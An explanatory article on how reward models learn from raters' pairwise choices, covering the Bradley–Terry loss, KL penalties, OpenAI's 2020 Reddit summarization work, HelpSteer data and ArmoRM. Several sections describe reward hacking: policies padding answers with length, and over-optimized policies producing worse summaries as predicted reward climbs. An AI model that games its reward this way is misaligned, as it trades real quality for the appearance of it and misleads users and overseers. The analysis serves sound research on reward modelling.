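# Reward models trained on rater comparisons: what they learn to score besides factual correctness

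## How a reward model is trained on pairs of answers

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To train one, developers of chat assistants have raters, usually paid contractors, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. They then adjust the reward model until its numbers predict such picks. Next, they train a second model, a language model called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

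The method was first used on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked them to choose the better one, which took three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward to these choices and trained the robot or game player on it. About an hour of rating was enough to produce a backflip. People can recognise a good backflip even though it is hard to write a formula for one, and much the same is true of a good answer. Researchers applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 and soon afterwards to instructions of every kind.

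A rater who compares two answers judges each as a whole, so completeness, context and practical usefulness affect the judgment as well as correctness. *Completeness*, called coverage in work on summaries, is how much of the information the asker needs is in the answer. For someone who asks how to renew a passport, that includes the form, the photo, the fee and the waiting time. *Context* is the background that makes those facts understandable, together with the answer's fit to the asker's situation, such as a warning that the usual wait would run past a trip the asker mentioned. *Practical usefulness* is how far the asker can act on the answer and succeed, which here means getting a valid passport. An answer that gives only the correct name of the form contains no error but does badly on all three.

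Lambert gives a small example in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in his course on RLHF. One answer is "Paris." The other also names Paris, and adds how long the city has been the capital and that the Eiffel Tower is there. The rater in the example prefers the longer answer, though a check of the city alone would mark both correct.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

The pipeline took its familiar form in InstructGPT, OpenAI's retrained version of its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers, and the researchers used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce the initial policy.

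The team next drew several answers from a language model for each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked them. Answers to the same prompt can differ because the model chooses each next word by a weighted random draw. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it and a label for the one the rater preferred. The label doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first let raters mark this on an eight-point scale, but Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that even those grades were reduced to a choice between two answers before reward-model training.

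To build the reward model, engineers usually copy a language model and replace its last layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number. They then train this copy on the preference pairs.

The last stage needs no raters at all. InstructGPT used about 31,000 further prompts without any labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. Without a brake this can go wrong quickly, because the scorer has only ever learned from answers of the kind in its training pairs, and its numbers for very different text are guesses. The policy therefore pays a price for drifting from its starting point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the quantity that training maximises as the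 average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy. An answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start receives a penalty of 2.3β. The average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the current policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty coefficient β is small in practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 2024 comparison of training methods, used 0.05 and reports that runs with larger reward models did better at 0.0325.

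Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, a share called the *win rate*. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), so training on preferences can improve accuracy too. The interesting cases are those where raters prefer the less accurate answer.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves open

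Training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer leads by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, its chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. To allow for carelessness, they also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

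Fitting the scorer means making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair the loss is

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

and training lowers its average over all pairs. If the preferred answer already leads by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13 and pulls on the scores about seven times as hard.

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If you add 5 to the score of every answer to one question about tax law, the 5 cancels, and neither the predictions nor the loss change. Zhao proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a tax answer does not mean the poem is better. Someone could in principle collect comparisons between answers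 to different kinds of prompts, but *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

The preferred answer may only be the less bad of the two. Lambert stresses that a pair can be good training data even if every answer to the prompt is wrong. Nothing in the loss requires an answer with a high score to be true.

The missing zero point does not affect the policy that would maximise the penalised objective. Zhao derives this policy exactly, and it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The same algebra leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate scorer.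 DPO replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the starting policy, so what follows about pairs and features also applies to DPO.

Raters may not behave as the formula assumes. Their preferences shift with time and framing, and on complicated answers they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest approximation that scores can express, measured by KL divergence on the pairs in the data. They single out one suspect case, in which someone makes the better answer by editing the worse one. This breaks the independence between winner and loser that would guarantee the formula fits.

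### Two rewards that need no rater

A *verifiable reward* comes from checking the answer. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the known result; for a coding task, it runs the code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it means the same thing for every prompt. But it doesn't distinguish between two correct solutions, even if one explains every step and the other is unreadable, and it can't be used for the many prompts that have no final answer to check. Among the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 11.2% for brainstorming, and only 2.6% for answers to questions based on a supplied text.

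For longer factual answers, one can count supported claims instead. A program, often itself a language model, splits the answer into separate factual statements, looks for evidence on each and marks it as supported or not. The ranking of answers then depends on how these marks are turned into a reward. *Factual precision* is the share of checkable claims that evidence supports, and *detail level* is the number of supported claims. If a short answer makes two claims, both supported, and a long one makes ten, eight of them supported, the short answer has a precision of 100% and a detail level of 2, while the long one has a precision of 80% and a detail level of 8. A reward on precision therefore ranks the short answer higher, and a reward on detail level ranks the long one higher, although both use the same fact-checks.

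Neither count measures whether the asker needed those claims. For example, eight true sentences about the history of passports would not help someone who needs to renew one.

### Why a rater may choose the less accurate answer

The trade between correctness and completeness is easiest to see with numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the ideal score as a weighted sum of quality dimensions, such as factual accuracy, coherence and politeness. Keep only two. Let the scorer multiply the share of correct claims by 2.0 and the share of needed points covered by 1.2, and let it compare these answers:

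| | Claims correct | Needed points covered | Learned score | Accuracy-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 100% | 20% | 2.00 + 0.24 = 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 80% | 90% | 1.60 + 1.08 = 2.68 | 0.8 |

Relative to B, A gains 0.4 for correctness and loses 0.84 for coverage, so the score difference is 0.4 − 0.84 = −0.44. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a 39% chance that a rater chooses A. Each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the two answers on that feature. Correctness has the larger weight, but coverage contributes more here because the answers differ by 70 percentage points in coverage and only 20 in correctness. The two scores would be equal if B were only 58% correct.

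A reward for accuracy alone always favors A, even if B were 99% correct, because greater coverage cannot make up for a single error. Which answer should win depends on what the errors are. For the passport, a wrong photo size in otherwise complete instructions would annoy the asker, but an answer that covers a fifth of the steps leaves the job undone. For a drug dose, the order would surely reverse. The example uses the same weights for every prompt, but Wang and colleagues argue that the right weights change with the question, and a preference label carries no information about which quality decided it.

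A 39% chance also means that about two in five raters prefer A. Policy training may not preserve that split. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B with equal probability. By Zhao's formula, the ideal trained policy favours B by a factor of exp(0.44 / β). At β = 1 the factor is 1.55, so B appears in 61% of cases, which matches the raters. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 6,600. Actual training only approximates this ideal, and the scale of the scores differs between reward models, so this figure is only illustrative. But in general, when the penalty is small, the policy almost always gives the answer that a moderate majority of raters prefer.

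The 39% may also not reflect a weighing of coverage against correctness, because many raters may have skimmed and taken whichever answer looked fuller. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in reward multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default lean unrelated to reward. Our raters' log-odds for A are −0.44, which could result from full attention, no default and a true difference of −0.44. They could also result from a true difference of +0.5 in favour of A, an attention factor of 0.2 and a default of −0.54. Both explanations fit the choices perfectly, but B is the better answer under the first and A is better under the second. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* includes a proposition that, for any reward, some set of defaults reproduces the data, so neither more labels of the same sort nor a larger reward model can identify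 the true reward. Doing so requires something from outside the choices, such as a restriction on what the defaults may be.

### How length gets credit for completeness

So far the two weights have been given, but in practice training has to find them. This creates a problem even if every rater is careful and cares only about completeness.

Start a scorer with two features, completeness and length, and both weights at zero. Every answer then scores zero, and the scorer gives each rater choice a probability of one half. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes each weight by

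step size × ½ × (average of the feature in preferred answers minus its average in rejected ones)

The ½ is the gap between the predicted chance and the rater's choice. Now suppose the two features always differ by the same amount on a common scale, so an answer that is 0.7 more complete is also 0.7 longer. If the preferred answer is ahead by that much in every pair, the first training step, with a step size of 1, gives completeness and length a weight of 0.35 each. Later steps keep the weights equal because each pair changes both by the same amount. If the raters' choices really depend only on completeness, with a weight of 1.2, training on enough pairs ends with weights of 0.6 each.

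On pairs like those in the data, this scorer makes exactly the same predictions as one with a weight of 1.2 on completeness and 0 on length, because only the sum of the two weights matters. Their predictions differ when an answer gets longer without becoming more complete. This scorer then adds 0.6 per unit of length, half of what it adds when a real gain in completeness brings its usual length with it. Length has become a *proxy feature*, a property that goes along with quality in the training pairs but isn't itself quality. A policy that learns to pad its answers is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

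The even split depends on measuring both features on the same scale. If length were measured in units that doubled its differences, its weight after the first step would also double. Real reward models are deep networks that don't receive either feature as a separate input, so how the network divides credit depends on which feature it can extract more easily, probably length. Wang and colleagues similarly say that reward models that score without reasoning first are suited to judging surface qualities such as style, politeness and detail.

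More pairs of the same kind do not help. Pukdee and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of a learned score, which grows as the training pairs become less able to distinguish one scoring rule from another. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, roughly the amount of variation in the direction where the features vary least. Their paper does not discuss length, but the bound applies to it. If completeness and length always vary together in the training pairs, completeness has no variation independent of length, so the eigenvalue is zero and the bound gives no guarantee at any sample size.

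Pairs in which completeness and length don't increase together help the reward model separate the two. Suppose that in one pair out of ten, both answers are equally complete and the rater prefers the shorter one, while in the other nine the preferred answer is one unit higher on both features. The first training step then adds 0.45 to the weight on completeness and 0.40 to the weight on length, so the counterexample makes little difference at first. At that step size, the weight on length rises for about nine steps before it starts to fall. A few counterexamples therefore correct the model slowly, and a training run that stops early keeps most of its reliance on length as a proxy for completeness.

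In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe simulated robots that failed badly when trained on a learned reward. They generated the preference labels from a known true reward, so they could check the trained policy against it. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The robot mostly folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this spinning an average of 45.0 and the successful policy 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the training algorithm. In another task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, where moving the spoon backwards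 also brings it closer to the mouth. The learned reward gave credit for the backward movement, and the policy carried the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

These experiments used robots with a handful of measured features, and their numerical results do not carry over to text. They do show that a scorer can be highly accurate on held-out pairs without having learned the right thing, because those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and share their coincidental patterns. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the scorer's input in the reaching task, the policy improved drastically, while accuracy on test pairs rose only slightly.

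If a feature never differs within a pair, the bracket in the formula is zero, so the gradient step leaves that feature's weight at zero throughout training. Suppose the prompts are so easy that both answers are always correct. Even if the raters care most about correctness, their choices can't show it, and the scorer gives it no weight. The policy can later start to make errors without losing any reward, and only the penalty for drifting discourages these errors. Conversely, Zhao observes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the scorer may learn coarse differences in format and miss subtle differences in truth.

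For mathematics, Lambert describes how a developer can make sure that the two answers differ in correctness, by pairing a solution whose final answer passes a check with one whose final answer fails. But if the correct solutions also tend to be more detailed, the reward model gives some weight to detail, as it did to length above. Wang and colleagues expect a scorer that cannot work through the problem itself to judge the solution by its amount of detail instead.

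## Reddit summaries, 2020: raters reward coverage

Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained language models to write such summaries from raters' choices. The experiment came about two years before InstructGPT, and its main policies, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, are much smaller than current models. But anyone can check a summary against its post, and OpenAI released the raters' choices and the instructions they followed, so other researchers could later examine what had influenced those choices.

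### How OpenAI collected the choices

The team started from about three million posts and kept 123,169 whose posters had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so 48 tokens are roughly 35 words. The researchers chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on judgments of quality. They used the posters' summaries as *reference summaries* and trained a first model to imitate them. This supervised model was both the starting policy and the baseline.

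Raters then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, which came from the post authors, the supervised models and earlier trained policies. A rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which exposes ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The reward model learned only from which summary the rater chose, through the loss described above.

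In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the team trained its raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest raters. On a subset of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The choices also reflect OpenAI's instructions, which list six qualities of a good summary and give more weight to those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Essence, meaning how well the summary represents the post, comes first and accuracy third, so a rater who chose a fuller summary with a small mistake over an incomplete one with none may have been following instructions.

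### Separate grades for coverage, accuracy and coherence

A choice between two summaries doesn't show why the rater made it, so OpenAI also had raters grade single summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales. For coverage, it asked them "how well does the summary cover the important information in the post?" Leaving out one important piece brought the grade down to 4. Accuracy meant agreement with the post, whether or not the post was true, and any invented or contradictory detail, however small, limited the grade to 5. Coherence meant that the summary was easy to understand on its own. The fourth scale was overall quality.

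The policies trained on the reward model beat the supervised ones on every rating scale, and by the widest margin on coverage. Accuracy also improved, so on average raters got fuller summaries without losing correctness. Raters gave a perfect overall grade to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. In direct comparisons, they preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

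One post shows what coverage adds. A 20-year-old man, nervous about his first ever date, wants tips. He is cycling to the beach the next day with a woman he met at a festival. The supervised model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and includes his question about what to bring and do. The trained policy's summary adds that this is his first date, that it is tomorrow, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. Someone giving advice would want to know most of that. However, the trained policy's summary leaves out how recently the two met, and it is slightly less faithful about his nerves, changing "really nervous" to "a bit nervous".

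The grades for another post, chosen at random, separate the qualities more sharply. An 18-year-old asks how to read a relationship after three dates, and raters graded these summaries among others:

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's own | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| The post's title, copied | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| The post's first two sentences, copied | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
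| The 6.7-billion trained policy's | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A reward for accuracy alone would rank the copied title above the post author's own summary and equal to the trained policy's. In all three Reddit posts for which Stiennon and colleagues print accuracy grades, both kinds of copying got a perfect 7. A policy rewarded only for accuracy could therefore reach the maximum by copying any sentence from the post.

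Across models, coverage grades were strongly correlated with overall grades. Coherence was high for every model, so it could explain little of the difference in overall grades, even if raters cared about it a lot.

Raters had more difficulty when coverage and accuracy conflicted directly. In one post, a woman dreads shopping for wedding dresses because her mother left when she was 14. She fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and she also has trouble organising her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never says. The other mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but is entirely accurate. Four raters chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this pair from ten disputed ones to illustrate the trade-off, so it can't show how often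 raters decide this way.

### Length as the rival explanation

The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the reference authors, usually near the upper limit, so raters may have just preferred more text. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which policies had written the two summaries and from the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the references fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

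Part of that third reflects better coverage, because a 45-token summary has room for facts that a 25-token one must omit. The regression attributes the benefit of those facts to length, so the correction removes the effect of some real coverage along with any preference for longer text. Still, the correction rules out length as the full explanation, and the trained policy also beat the supervised one at every summary length the team compared.

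A test on news articles also suggests that raters reward coverage rather than length itself. The team ran its Reddit-trained models on the articles and measured how the overall grade changed with summary length. An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter trained policy but only 0.38 for its supervised counterpart. If raters rewarded length itself, the two gains should be similar. The comparison is rough because the trained policy's summaries were also longer, averaging 175 characters against 127 for the supervised model's.

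The preferred summaries in the training pairs are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the experiment, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found medians of 32 and 30 tokens. When raters compared two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, always picking the longer one would have matched their choice 56.9% of the time. It would have matched the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's ranking 60.3% of the time, so the model's rankings tracked length a little more closely than the raters' choices did. Policy training with a weak drift penalty can amplify even a small preference for length.

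### What the reward model did with edited summaries

Comparing summaries that differ in one known way makes it easier to see whether the reward model learned more than length. The team asked raters to improve summaries with minimal edits, then had other raters compare the two versions without telling them which was edited. These raters preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 79.4% of the time.

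Correcting a single fact could raise or lower the score. When a rater corrected "a girl told me she loved me" to "liked me", the score rose by 0.82, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 69% chance that a rater prefers the correction. In another summary, a friend smashes the writer's phone. The rater corrected the loss of a good friend to the loss of a good phone, and the score fell by 0.64. The team also swapped the people in a summary, so that the person who did something became the person it was done to. The larger reward model scored the original above the swapped version in 97.2% of cases. Swapping roles barely changes the length or vocabulary, so the model must have learned something about who did what.

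It did much worse when an improvement made the summary shorter. Raters preferred such edits 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model favoured them only 62.6% of the time. An appendix gives slightly different figures and adds the edits that lengthened the summary:

| Edit | Raters preferred it | 6.7-billion reward model favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

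Raters preferred the improved summary about 12 points less often when the edit shortened it than when the edit lengthened it. For the reward model, the drop was 23 points. The model and the raters agreed almost exactly on longer edits, but in those cases a preference for length and a preference for better content favour the same version. The two preferences conflict on shorter edits, which is why the model's errors show up there.

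Repeating a post's title adds length but no information, yet the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the doubled title above the single one in about 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger model did better on another test. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people tend to ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people only tell embarrassing stories. The smaller model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger one. The smaller model had apparently learned that a question at the end is a sign of a good summary, which is true for many advice posts but not for these stories.

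### When the policy pushes too hard

These weaknesses matter little while the policy stays close to its starting point. The final policies used a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 and ended at a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties, and had raters compare their summaries with the reference summaries. The summaries improved at first. With further training, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

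Stiennon and colleagues printed samples from a policy that had drifted to a KL divergence of about 250. For a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, mentioned "negatively effecting" consequences and ended with a plea for help. Nearly the same phrases recur in summaries about a broken fridge, a roommate who pockets rent and a secretive girlfriend. Several summaries mention an attempted compromise that the reference summary doesn't. The samples are long and badly written, but the team notes that they still convey the rough gist of the post, so they retain some coverage.

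A simpler reward had the same problem. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used the learned reward to choose.

Huang and colleagues saw the same failure in their reproduction. Two of their 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and achieved higher penalised rewards than the other runs. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare texts in place of a rater) preferred these two policies' summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

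### Which factors drove the choices

OpenAI chose the questions behind the coverage and accuracy grades. In *DecipherPref* (2023), Hu, Song and colleagues instead studied which summaries the raters chose. They had GPT-4 describe each summary in 5,000 of the released pairs, on points such as whether it served the same purpose as the post and how many of its facts were invented. They used simple counts for other measures, such as length and the share of the post's wording that a summary reused.

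They then counted wins between these factors. When a rater preferred one summary to another, each factor found only in the preferred summary counted as beating each factor found only in the other. They used a Bradley–Terry model to convert the wins into strengths, where a factor's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two.

| Factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post (strongest) | 0.0742 |
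| Clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Same style as the post | 0.0499 |
| High coverage of the post's wording | 0.0395 |
| No invented facts | 0.0377 |
| Very long, in characters | 0.0335 |
| Short, in characters | 0.0139 |
| Minimal coverage | 0.0130 |
| Many invented facts (weakest) | 0.0067 |

Having no invented facts ranks only seventh among the favoured factors, but having many is the weakest factor of all. The factor strengths imply that a summary with no invented facts beats one with many 85% of the time, while a summary with high coverage beats one with minimal coverage 75% of the time. Heavy fabrication therefore hurt a summary more than thin coverage did. Having a single invented fact was neither among the most favoured factors nor among the least, which fits the wedding-dress pair, where raters forgave one error.

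High coverage ranks low in the table partly because Hu and colleagues defined it more narrowly than OpenAI did. They measured how much of the post's wording a summary reused, regardless of importance. OpenAI asked raters how well a summary covered the important information, and told them that a summary with good coverage also matches the post's purpose, such as asking for advice. Matching the post's purpose, the top factor in the table, is therefore part of what OpenAI called coverage.

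The ranking is approximate in other ways. In hand checks, GPT-4 extracted the facts correctly from 43 of 50 summaries and was 89% accurate at spotting invented facts. Good qualities also tend to occur together. For example, clear summaries in the writer's own style usually contain fewer invented facts. When a summary wins, the league method gives each of its good qualities a win, even if the rater noticed only one.

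*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2024) later reanalyzed OpenAI's data using the graded summaries instead of the direct choices. It scored each factor by taking the share of pairs in which the factor favored the better-rated summary and subtracting the share in which it favored the worse-rated one. Matching the post's purpose scored 0.596, and matching its formality scored 0.594. When two summaries differed in purpose, the one that matched the post had the better rating about 80% of the time. Using words that don't appear in the post scored −0.167, so raters mildly disliked new vocabulary.

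Oh and colleagues also asked newer language models to write summaries that would deserve each grade from 1 to 5. GPT-4o almost always made the higher-grade summary longer (0.978 for length). It also used more new words in the higher-grade summary, although the 2020 raters had marked these down. New raters still preferred GPT-4o's higher-grade summary in 72% of pairs. When they preferred a much shorter, lower-grade summary, it generally still conveyed the main point of the post but left out extras such as the ages of the people involved.

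## Raters' stated reasons in the HelpSteer datasets

OpenAI's summary data record which summary a rater chose but not why, so Hu and colleagues had to infer the reasons. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters grade answers to many kinds of prompts on five attributes. In the newer versions, they also choose between two answers and write down why.

### Five grades and a choice

HelpSteer2, released in 2024, contains about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Raters grade every answer from 0 to 4 on these attributes:

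| Attribute | What the grade measures |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How well the answer serves the request overall |
| Correctness | Whether the answer contains all the relevant facts, without errors |
| Coherence | How clear and consistent the writing is |
| Complexity | How much expertise it would take to write the answer |
| Verbosity | How much detail the answer gives, relative to what the prompt asks for |

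Helpfulness is the only overall rating. A high grade for complexity or verbosity is neither good nor bad in itself. Correctness covers both factual accuracy and completeness, so an answer that gives only the right name of the passport form should lose marks for correctness because it is incomplete.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the raters then compared the two answers. They could call either one slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. Three to five raters judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three verdicts closest to one another. They dropped pairs where those three were still far apart or averaged out to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect),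 rose from 0.489 before the filtering to 0.878 after it, though removing dissenting verdicts is bound to increase it.

Raters' preferences between two answers correlate strongly (0.90) with the difference in the answers' helpfulness grades. This may partly be because raters stayed consistent with grades they had given moments earlier. The preferences also reflect differences that the grades don't capture, since raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades.

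For a reward model, the other four grades seem to add little to the helpfulness grade. The team trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict helpfulness alone and another to predict all five attributes. On RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, the helpfulness-only version averaged 93.0% and the five-attribute version 92.4%. Raters may still care about correctness and coherence, but the helpfulness grade probably already reflects both.

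### What the written reasons mention

Raters' stated reasons depend partly on their instructions. NVIDIA told raters that when criteria conflict, instruction following comes first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. It also told them to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer answers that challenge a false premise or admit uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. OpenAI's instructions for Reddit summaries ranked accuracy lower, in third place.

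*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection of 40,476 pairs, of which 12% concern science and engineering, 22% concern code, and 20% are in languages other than English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed work experience in software. Every rater had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words without using a language model.

Keyword counts are a rough measure of what these justifications discuss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a reported 12.9% contain a word for correctness and 11.0% a word for helpfulness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the reported shares are 49.4% and 16.5%. The two projects had different prompts, raters and instructions, so the roughly fourfold increase in mentions of correctness may not reflect an equal increase in how much raters cared about it.

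Counts like these miss many reasons. A rater who writes "Answer 2 puts the treaty in 1921 instead of 1919" has rejected an answer for a factual error without using any word for correctness. Raters also have to leave out lesser reasons because they can write at most 50 words. Counts can also pick up a correctness word when correctness wasn't the reason, as in "both are correct, but the first is easier to follow," where clarity decided the choice. A rater who chose on a general impression still has to give a reason, and may cite correctness because it sounds respectable.

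NVIDIA instructs raters to treat misleading or incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones. The keyword list for correctness also reportedly includes "complete", "missing" and "informative". Some raters who call an answer more correct therefore mean that it left less out, so even a perfect count of correctness reasons would not be a count of factual errors. The high share of correctness words in the newer data could reflect a strong preference for accuracy, for completeness, or for both.

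Training on raters' written reasons has not produced better reward models so far. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write a justification and then name the better answer. It averaged 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version that learned only to name the better answer reached 90.0% and the best ordinary scorer trained on the same pairs reached 94.1%. Writing justifications slightly improved accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons (82.2% against 80.0%) but reduced it on mathematics and code. Perhaps the model learned to imitate the wording of reasons without learning to check them. A few thousand short justifications may also be too few to teach it to do so.

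### ArmoRM: one score for each attribute

A single reward score, like a bare choice, comes without reasons. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers about what mitochondria do in a cell. One correctly says in a sentence that they generate energy. The other wrongly says that they make proteins, and is much longer. A reward model gives the first answer 1.23 and the second −0.92, but nobody can tell from these scores whether the model detected the error or penalized the length.

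ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, produces 19 labelled scores and combines them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it from an already trained Bradley–Terry reward model (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). They replaced the layer that outputs the single score with one that has 19 outputs, and froze everything else. They fitted these outputs to grades from eight datasets, rescaled from 0 to 1. Since most answers have grades from only one dataset, training ignores the missing grades.

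Five of ArmoRM's outputs predict the five attributes in the original HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Another five predict GPT-4's grades in the UltraFeedback dataset for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The rest cover safety, general quality and several properties of code. There are two helpfulness outputs because HelpSteer's human graders and GPT-4 followed different instructions. A label in ArmoRM therefore refers to a particular grader and set of instructions as well as to a quality.

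ArmoRM combines its 19 scores into one by weighting them. A small second network, the gate, sets each score's weight based on the prompt, because safety matters much more for a request for a dangerous recipe than for a request for help with algebra. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The team trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs from ten datasets.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any mixture with non-negative weights would have favoured wordy answers. The team corrected each score rᵢ before mixing:

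r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback answers. The final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. Like the length adjustment for Reddit summaries, this correction can remove some deserved credit for completeness.

ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from. Much of the gain came from mathematics and code, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. The combined score predicts well on this benchmark, but that doesn't show that each output measures the attribute it is named after.

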